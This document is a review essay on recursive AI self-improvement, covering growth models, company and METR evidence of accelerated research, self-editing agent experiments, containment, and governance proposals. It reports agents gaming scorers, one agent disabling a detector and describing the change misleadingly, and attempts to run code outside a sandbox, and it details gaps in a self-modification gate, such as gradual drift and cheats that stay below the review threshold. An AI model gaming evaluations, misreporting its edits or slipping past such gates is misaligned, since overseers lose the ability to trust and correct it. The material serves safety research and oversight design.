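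Findings from small experiments may also fail on large models. In another test, Anthropic had a team of agents work on the AI safety problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A company can test many such findings at a larger scale and keep the few that work, but those tests need a lot of computing power, which a cheaper agent doesn't provide.

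The last link is from better models back to better research. A new model can replace the old one in an existing harness, and it can also be better at rewriting that harness. But the gains from harness work often shrink as models improve, and an evolved rewriter showed no clear advantage in AIDE²'s ignition test. That test kept the language models fixed, however. A loop in which an agent helped to train a new model and then ran on it might continue to improve after a harness-only loop has leveled off. It would also be much slower and more expensive. AIDE² tried a new harness about every two hours, which is impossible if each candidate needs a newly trained frontier model.

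### A model of accelerating progress

Even if all these links hold, progress may slow down, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than research effort grows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, analyze this with a model that economists developed for innovation in general. One form of it is

g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, g is its growth rate, and θ is a constant. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI agents and the computing power for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort speeds up progress. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly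 ideas get harder to find as A rises.

If research effort stays constant and β is above zero, progress slows down. Studies of past software progress by researchers at Epoch AI and Forethought, two research organizations, suggest that this is the normal case. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that R rises in proportion to A. Then g changes as

A^(λ−β)

and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies g by 2^0.1, or 1.07. After ten doublings, progress is twice as fast as at the start. With β = 0.8, each doubling multiplies g by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, and after ten doublings progress has slowed to a quarter of its original speed. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. In this model, machines can do all the designing and progress can still slow down.

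R may also rise more slowly than A. If R grows as A^k, the condition for acceleration becomes

(λ/β) · k > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β from past growth. If A has grown at a steady rate, the growth in effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. According to a 2024 estimate, A triples every year. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so λ/β is about 1.

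The estimate of k uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling A adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For k to reach 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, which means each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not shown a clear benefit to engineers. Its models have since gained 16 points, and its staff have reported producing four times as much with AI as without. Because 4^(1/16) is 1.09, this implies a 9% increase in output per point and a k of about 0.56. Doubling A would then raise research effort by only 48%. With λ and β both at 0.6, g would fall to 0.83 of its previous value unless companies added people or chips.

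Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse it:

| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 15% | 9% |
| A grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
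| The true gain in output is twofold instead of fourfold | 15% | 4% |
| Output doubled during the last four points alone | 15% | 19% |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model, while the threefold figure covers only the first stage of training. But research effort may also have grown faster than in the central estimate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A twofold gain in output is plausible because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The last row is hypothetical, but it shows how an average over 16 points could hide a recent acceleration.

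The experiments with self-editing agents don't measure any of these exponents directly. A loop with a fixed rewriter and a fixed number of steps resembles research with constant effort, and AIDE² and the hyperagents did slow down, as the model predicts if β is above zero. But a ceiling on the benchmark or luck could also explain the slowdown. Weco could estimate λ for its own loop by giving some runs twice as many rewrites at a time and comparing their progress with that of the other runs. The ignition test came closest to measuring k, since it tested whether a better agent also does better research on agents.

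A harness gain also enters the formula in a different place from a better training method. It lets the same model do more research for the same money, so it raises R and leaves A unchanged at first. With λ at 0.6, a new harness that raised total research effort by 30% would raise g by 17%. This increase would happen only once unless the faster research in turn increased effective research effort.

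### Limits on computing power

Writing code faster does not by itself reduce the computing power that experiments need. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If each new idea needs a large experiment, a company with a million agents could still be limited by its supply of chips. Economists want to know how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt to measure this as inconclusive.

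Better algorithms may themselves require more computing power. An extreme version of this idea gives a model's capability C as

C = min(A, T) · T

where T is the computing power used for training. If T stays fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but any further increase in A has no effect. Real algorithms are unlikely to be this restrictive, though there is evidence that past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. Developers may have found such improvements because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

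Acceleration could also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training has two necessary stages whose costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

and each stage accounts for half the cost at the start. If agents make the second stage almost free, total efficiency doubles and then stops rising, because the first stage still costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some parts also have a natural ceiling: code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. A harness around a fixed model may be in a similar position, since no amount of better prompting or searching will give the model abilities that only training can add.

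Agents can reduce these limits somewhat. AIDE²'s dollar limit covered running code as well as using the model, so the loop rewarded versions that got more out of each experiment. More capable AI also earns more money, which companies can spend on chips and data. But building data centers takes much longer than rewriting a harness, and it depends on public consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the United States.

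### What AI companies report

The best evidence on the speed of AI research comes from inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), published in November, added an index called the OpenAI ECI to its measures of research output. An index of capability is closer to what the growth model needs than a count of experiments or lines of code. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some of the November results, which vary widely by type of task.

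| Measure | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Counts all lines equally, however important they are |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic considers it almost certainly an overstatement of productivity |
| Output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 times (median of 130 staff estimates) | People tend to overestimate the benefit |
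| Agent work per day of human work at OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 eight-hour days | Measures how long agents run, whether or not the work is useful |
| Research tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's agents complete alone, November 2026 | 46% | Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models |

Most of these figures describe activity, which can grow much faster than progress. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company had much more computing power than before. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such numbers, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

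METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined several of these claims. A short research update by Thomas Kwa in METR's *Notes* argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that individual researchers at Anthropic are more than twice as productive. Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

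Judgment is harder to measure than output. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgment is therefore improving, but these results don't show that it is better than a researcher's.

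### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use models for free for the work.

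METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

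The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress and make the doubling look partly like a measurement error. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the comparison would understate that progress.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate and would be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next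 year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust its judgment about that material. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

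The study is still much better evidence of faster progress than staff surveys or counts of code, because it measures the models that the research produced. But it compares the average speed in two periods, and a speed that has doubled may stay at its new level. Progress would be compounding if its speed kept rising as the models improved, without a matching rise in staff or chips. One year of data is too little to establish this, especially if other causes explain part of the change in late 2025.

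### How this differs from an agent editing itself

The improving system in METR's study is a whole company. Claude writes code and runs experiments that help people build the next Claude, which has new weights. People choose the goals, decide which results to believe and approve the training runs. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by September 2026. "Leading" means that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. At OpenAI, very little of the text that coding agents produce is high-level planning. Among the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, over half needed at least one human intervention.

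AIDE² ran without people for eight days, but it could change only a harness, and its gains were modest. Anthropic's process, which can change nearly everything about a model, still depends on people at many points. The doubling at Anthropic isn't evidence that self-editing harnesses speed up AI development, because Claude could be saving time on ordinary programming without any agent rewriting itself. AIDE²'s success also doesn't show that a company could remove people from its research, because Weco's engineers chose the tasks and wrote the scoring in advance.

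John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in an Associated Press article published by ABC News that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. Many technologies, including computers, are likewise used to develop their successors. In the growth model, this feedback need not lead to an explosion, because it can raise the rate of progress and still be too weak to keep raising it.

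### Forecasts and doubts

Some forecasters think the feedback may already be strong enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares METR's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

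If the acceleration compounds, Cotra adds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose, for example, that a year's worth of progress at the old rate now takes six months, the next takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. The total never exceeds twelve months, however many years' worth are added. But if each year's worth takes six months, ten years' worth takes five years. The forecast therefore depends on whether the speedup keeps growing, which METR's data can't yet show.

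Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also considers it possible that AI will fully automate its own improvement within a year. He points out that progress is several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR found no obvious bottlenecks, but a limit on experiments might become visible only after agents have removed the delays in programming.

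Forecasts made before METR's study vary widely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, was more cautious, telling Der Spiegel in July that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). They may have been forecasting different things, because training one successor is easier than improving indefinitely. Both also have a stake in the subject, Clark through Anthropic and Clune as co-founder of a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

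In the same article, the computer scientist Zitong Yang, who was about to join OpenAI, gives two reasons for doubt: people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and AI is not good enough at judging its own results. Yang argues that self-improvement may stop after the first loop if a system can't tell whether its new version is better. The harness experiments avoid this problem by giving the agent a test that people wrote. There is some progress on judging results without such a test. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

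Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that METR's measures favor problems with answers that a program can check. Companies train their models on these problems, so progress on them may not extend to the rest of research. He also doubts that many copies of one model can supply the variety of ideas that research needs. As evidence, he describes a study in which agents worked on research questions from scientists' unpublished papers and the scientists graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they were poor at using feedback and at recognizing when an approach had failed.

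This is a strong objection to forecasts of full automation in the near future, but a weaker one to forecasts of further acceleration, since people can choose the questions while agents do more of the other work. METR limits its main estimate to well-specified tasks, so the two accounts are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think AI could accelerate in areas such as programming and mathematics well before it does in work that is harder to check.

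AIDE₈₅ also suggests that some of the failings Salvaggio describes may be easier to fix than others. AIDE₀ tended to keep refining a single draft, which is much like failing to recognize a dead end, and the outer loop reduced this tendency without changing the model. But each of AIDE₈₅'s strategies was a way to raise a score it was given. Deciding that the score measures the wrong thing, or that the question isn't worth answering, would require a different kind of change.

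## What this means for keeping self-modifying systems under control

The fixed model, evaluator and selection rule probably limit how far these agents can improve, but they also help people keep the agents under control. A developer who wants more improvement has a reason to make more parts editable, but once an agent can change a part, people can no longer rely on that part as a check.

### What contained the experiments

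The most basic safeguard is a sandbox. Zhang and colleagues ran every version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in an isolated environment with limited network access. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a stricter set-up for a research agent that can edit its own harness. The agent's sandboxes normally have no network connection and never contain the scoring code, the hidden data or any passwords.

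A sandbox protects the host computer and the outside world from accidents and misuse. A more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw in the sandbox. Even GPT-4 occasionally tried to run code outside the sandbox in the STOP experiments. Ganesan saw no escape attempts but did not search for them systematically in the logs.

Real-world access is a harder problem, because an agent that sends emails or runs laboratory equipment needs an opening in the sandbox. The Infinity Machine has a small opening in its fully autonomous mode, where some agents go online to read the literature but only the human operator can publish anything. A sandbox also covers only the experiment, so if a company trains new weights inside one and then releases the model, the containment ends. Zhang and colleagues did not use their evolved agents for real software work.

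Time and cost limits stop a faulty agent from running forever or spending all the money. They work even if nobody understands the agent, as long as the code that enforces them is out of the agent's reach. Ganesan added a limit of $4 per run after one run cost $7.15. But a fixed sum buys more as agents improve. One Infinity Machine agent improved on a published record in quantum information in 42 minutes for $0.60, so a small budget doesn't guarantee a small effect. Training new weights would require a much larger budget, but an agent with access to other computers or a payment account could use resources that the limit doesn't count.

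An archive of every version lets people find out when the agent made a change and go back to an earlier version. This still works with a more capable agent if the agent can't alter the archive. A company can also restore an old copy of a model's weights, but nobody can read the difference between two sets of weights as they can read a code edit. Restoring an old version also doesn't undo some actions the newer one has taken, such as sending an email.

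Keeping the evaluator and the selection rule out of an agent's reach prevents it from raising its own grade directly, but not from exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. Ganesan's agents exploited such flaws on four occasions, usually within one round. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers. An agent rewrote four of the network's five adjustable numbers as constants in the code and reported only one adjustable number. A more capable agent would probably find more such flaws. If its weights were also editable, training on the scores could build the tendency to exploit flaws into the model itself. Real-world tasks are harder to score because the results may take months to appear.

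### One gate in detail

The Infinity Machine has an explicit gate for self-modifications. Ganesan divides the system into a kernel, which the agent can't change, and a "genome", which it can. The genome contains the prompts, tools, stored advice and instructions for the agent that proposes edits, so the agent can edit the rewriting procedure too, as in Hyperagents. For each proposal, the agent states the problem, its cause and the expected improvements, and the kernel later compares those predictions with the results.

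The kernel first checks which files have changed. It then runs the old and new versions on two small sets of programming tasks, such as planning a route or packing items into bins. If S₁ and S₂ are the average scores on the two sets and C is the total cost, the new version has to satisfy

S₁(new) ≥ S₁(old) − 0.03

S₂(new) ≥ S₂(old) − 0.03

C(new) ≤ 1.5 · C(old)

Ganesan calls the second set held-out, although its scores are also used in deciding which edits to keep. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review, since such a jump may indicate cheating.

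| Rule | What it stops | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Only permitted files may change | Direct edits to the scoring code or the gate | Exploiting a flaw in the scoring code |
| At most 12 files per edit | An edit that touches the whole system | A very long edit to one file, or a large change split into several edits |
| Neither score may fall by more than 0.03 | A sudden loss of ability | A slow decline: ten edits could lower a score by 0.30 |
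| Cost at most 1.5 times the old version's | A sudden rise in spending | A gradual rise: five edits could multiply the cost by 7.6 |
| A person reviews gains above 0.3 | Automatic acceptance of an implausibly large gain | A cheat that raises the score by less |

The gradual failures are possible because each version only has to match the one before it. The kernel could prevent them by also comparing every candidate with the original agent.

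The rule about human review could not have taken effect in the one test that Ganesan reports. The old version already scored 0.927 on one set and 1.000 on the other, out of a maximum of 1, so even an edit that cheated could have gained at most 0.073. A threshold based on the share of remaining failures that an edit removes would still work when scores are near the maximum.

Noise can also let a bad edit through, since the gate runs each task only once. An edit can pass without improving the agent, because the minimum gain is zero. The most serious gap is that five small programming tasks reveal little about how the agent behaves elsewhere. An edit could make the agent more willing to exploit a lenient scorer or delete files without asking, without changing its scores on those tasks.

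The gate has graded only one edit, which added four pieces of advice, such as not to repeat searches that earlier runs had tried. The first score rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and the second stayed at 1.000. But the kernel rejected the edit because the cost rose by a factor of 2.02, from $2.72 to $5.50. All of the system's discoveries therefore came from its original harness. The gate worked as designed, but one rejection on cost is very little evidence of how it would handle hundreds of edits.

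The split between kernel and genome would have prevented the DGM's problem with missing markers, because the Infinity Machine's kernel records tool use itself. It would also block any edit to a scoring script, including an honest repair like the one in AIDE₈₅. Blocking all such edits is probably the right choice, since the agent can still report the fault to a person. Two of Ganesan's agents did this when a checking script crashed.

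A gate can only be as reliable as the scoring it uses. In one autonomous run, an agent wrote its own task, sorting 31 numbers with a fixed sequence of as few comparisons as possible, but accidentally reversed the scale so that longer sequences scored higher. A sequence of 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel had tested the scoring on known examples, one agent had tried to break it with 23 invalid solutions, and another had independently checked the final result. All three checks missed the mistake because they tested whether the program accepted the right solutions, not whether it ranked them correctly. The mistake did no damage only because no agent found a sequence of 179 comparisons.

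The same kind of check did prevent an error in another run. An agent had chosen a problem with a supposed record of 215, and the auditing agent found that the public record was already 223. Without the audit, the system could have reported an old result as new.

### A record of every change is not an explanation

The DGM's archive contains every code change and test result, so anyone can trace an agent's history. But Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to understand. This has begun to happen on a small scale in AIDE². Every accepted rewrite is on record, but Srikanth and colleagues can't say which parts of AIDE₈₅ produce its gains or which are useless leftovers from earlier steps.

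Measuring each rewrite's effect would be possible but would take many gradings. With the random error assumed earlier, detecting the effect of an average accepted rewrite takes about 11 gradings of each version. Comparing AIDE₈₅ with seven copies, each lacking one of the rewrites, would take about 88 gradings, nearly as many as the whole search. Testing every pair of rewrites, in case some work only together, would add 21 copies and 231 gradings. Many of these copies might not run, because later rewrites build on earlier code.

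Harness code can at least be studied this way. Simple algebra showed that AIDE₈₅'s penalty for lucky scores was useless. No comparable analysis is possible for a change to billions of weights. A developer who lets an agent edit its weights could still undo the edits but would lose most of the ability to find out what they do before using them.

Agents' notes can help people find problems. In two of the four cases in which Ganesan's agents gamed a scorer, they had described the exploit in their reports before he noticed it in the scores. One agent listed the constants in its tiny network as a risk that a reviewer might object to. Reading the notes takes almost no effort, but they are useful only if they are accurate. For example, the comment on the DGM agent's missing markers made the change sound like routine tidying.

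### Does safety erode unless someone measures it?

A common worry about these loops is that an agent will lose any safe behavior that doesn't contribute to its grade. Zhang and colleagues say only that the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety. A loop that ignores safety doesn't necessarily reduce it, so the argument also needs a reason why the changes the loop keeps would tend to make the agent less safe.

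A simple model shows what that reason could be. Suppose each rewrite changes the grade by x and some unmeasured safety property by y. If the two are roughly linearly related, the expected change in safety is

E[y | x] = μ + β(x − x̄)

where μ is the average change in safety over all proposed rewrites, x̄ is the average change in grade, and β is the slope of the relationship. The loop keeps rewrites with a high x.

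If β is negative, safety and the grade conflict, and the loop selects against safety. This could easily happen with a harness. Suppose an agent has a second model approve any command that deletes files. Each approval costs money, so a version without this step could try more solutions within AIDE²'s dollar limit and earn a higher grade. The Infinity Machine's cost rule would also make it harder to add such a step.

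If β is zero, safety can still decline because μ is negative. A safeguard usually has to work in one particular way, so an unrelated edit is more likely to break it than to improve it. If the average rewrite lowered some measure of safety by one point, seven accepted rewrites would lower it by about seven points. But if β is positive and large enough, safety improves even though nobody measures it.

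Several experiments have found a decline in safety. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked how often models from three families refused unsafe requests while two self-improvement methods trained them for 500 steps. The refusal rate started at 96–99%, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, and ended at around 70–75%. The similarity across models and methods makes a chance result unlikely. But the decline leveled off, so it doesn't show that safety would keep falling. The methods also changed the models' weights, which the harness experiments don't do.

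*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests why this happens. Developers usually add safety training late, after a model has learned most of its abilities, and research suggests that further training can easily wear it away. If so, some of the lost refusals may result from retraining in general rather than from self-improvement.

Two other suggested causes could affect agents with fixed weights. An agent may trust unvetted information too much, including its own past experience, and repeated feedback may strengthen its focus on completing tasks. The study found problems in agents' tools and memories as well as in retrained models. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of memory by keeping the model fixed while the agent collects notes on past tasks and consults the three most relevant ones at each step. The researchers compare how often attacks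 on the agent succeed before and after it builds up these notes. In the household setting, all the notes come from harmless tasks, so neither new weights nor harmful examples could explain an increase in successful attacks.

*SEABench* (2026) objects that earlier work compares changed agents with unchanged ones without tracing particular failures to particular changes. Some of those failures may be due to chance. The paper introduces a benchmark for tracing failures to changes in agents with fixed weights on long tasks. Self-editing agents suit this kind of test because the archive contains every version. Researchers could undo one change, repeat the failed task several times, and see whether the failure disappears.

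The best evidence that safe behavior doesn't inevitably erode comes from AIDE², where reward hacking on kernels declined even though the loop never measured it. In the model, β may have been positive, since a similar fault lowered the private scores. This is one property in one line of agents, but it suggests that the loop can preserve or strengthen safe behavior that also helps the agent score well. Safe behavior that takes time or money, such as asking for permission, is at greater risk and needs to be measured separately.

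Measuring a property isn't always enough to control it. The DGM's loop measured invented tool results, but it gave a perfect score to the agent that had disabled the detector.

### Using self-improvement to make agents safer

Zhang and colleagues think self-improvement could make AI safer. If the evaluator also rewarded safety and transparency, the loop might produce better safeguards, just as it produced a better editing tool. They also suggest building in Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written set of principles, and keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so it can evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary. The Infinity Machine's kernel already partly fills this role.

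This approach depends on a good test of safety, which the detector experiment lacked. A hidden second test would help, but some properties, such as an agent's behavior in a rare emergency, are hard to test at all.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Conitzer objects to having AI do all the research on making AI safe. People would still have to build the system that does this research, and any mistake in that last piece of human safety work could affect everything that followed. Conitzer still thinks some automated safety research would be better than none if companies go ahead anyway.

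### Keeping people in the loop

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) of Meta argue against self-improvement without people and propose "co-improvement", in which people and AI choose problems, design experiments and analyze errors together. People could then steer the research, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal. They also expect co-improvement to be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things. They want developers to measure and train a model's skill at research collaboration, as developers already do with coding.

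Their position paper has no experiments, but Ganesan's results give some support to the claim about speed. In the campaigns he led, the Infinity Machine improved on published results for four open problems in quantum information, while its three fully autonomous runs only matched existing records. In one of the successful campaigns, the first session found nothing, and the next produced the new result after Ganesan replaced the agents' list of search strategies. Comparing the human-led campaigns with the autonomous runs isn't a fair test, since there were only three autonomous runs and they worked on different problems. Several of the human-led campaigns also failed to improve on the record.

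Human approval would cause little delay at the pace of the harness experiments. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days, so an engineer could have spent a whole day on each one while the loop continued testing other proposals. Approval would be much harder in a company where agents already write code faster than people can review it.

Approval is also worth little if the person approving doesn't understand the change. Conitzer compares this to a judge who has to decide on bail and sees that an opaque program has labeled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to reject a superhuman AI's argument that its successor is safe. The difficulty of understanding AIDE₈₅ is therefore a practical problem for human oversight, because a reviewer could read each rewrite and still not know what it contributes.

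Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to eventually produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. People would still have to decide whether to let such a system run alone, but co-improvement would give them more chances to learn about the risks first.

### Limits and pauses

Others want to restrict self-improvement now. In an Associated Press report, a physics professor calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity" (*As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'*, Fortune, 2026). Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, warned in September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and called for global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits (Katanich, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, 2026).

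In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) supports Türk's more specific request that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement now, until research has made it safe. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He also wants governments to invest in ways to verify what computer hardware is doing, which could make an agreement between the United States and China enforceable.

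How much enforcement a pause needs depends on what each company wants. Conitzer describes a meeting on AI safety in October 2026 at which some participants saw a Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone would be better off if nobody started the process, but each company does better by starting, whatever the others do. A promise to wait is then worthless without penalties. Other participants disagreed. If a company believes that starting would be dangerous even for itself, it prefers to wait as long as its rivals do too. It then mainly needs proof that they are waiting, which inspections could provide.

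Agreeing on when a pause should end is also hard. Conitzer's working group at the meeting had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others proposed conditions ranging from fixing security flaws in computer systems to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with human interests. Conitzer thinks they differed so much because they imagined different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, which still acts mainly through computers. Others imagined AI that builds and controls robots, or AI whose thinking people could no longer follow. Better computer security would help a good deal with the first kind of AI but hardly at all with the last.

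### Rules and company commitments

A rule on "recursive self-improvement" would first have to define the term. The essay *recursive self improvement is three different things*, posted on the forum LessWrong, separates improvements to the code around a model, which are already happening, from two other processes the term can mean. It argues that the three differ in speed, visibility to outsiders, and implications for governance. A broad ban could cover an agent that writes itself a better editing tool, while a narrow one could miss a company whose agents do most of the work of training the next model.

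The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, finds broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk but no consensus on which signs should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is trying to develop practical thresholds for these responses. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which set-ups need stronger safeguards.

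One useful sign of how much protection a system needs would be which parts of itself it can edit. An agent that can change only its prompts and tools needs less protection than one that can also change its weights, its evaluator or the rule for accepting changes. An inspector could establish what a system can edit from its access permissions, without predicting how capable it will become. This sign wouldn't be enough by itself, because people can also speed up AI development with agents that never edit themselves.

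Some company commitments and proposals directly concern self-improvement. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. That threshold would catch a general acceleration but not a self-editing agent whose gains are small. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called on AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. Preparing for a slowdown is a much weaker commitment than agreeing in advance on when it would start. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems. Brakel welcomed the offer but warned governments not to protect the companies from liability in return.

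Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in late September 2026, the broadest recent agreement in the United States. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord's safeguards are general, but auditors could apply them to self-modifying agents by checking whether an agent can reach its own scoring code, whether its archive is complete, and who must approve changes to its weights.
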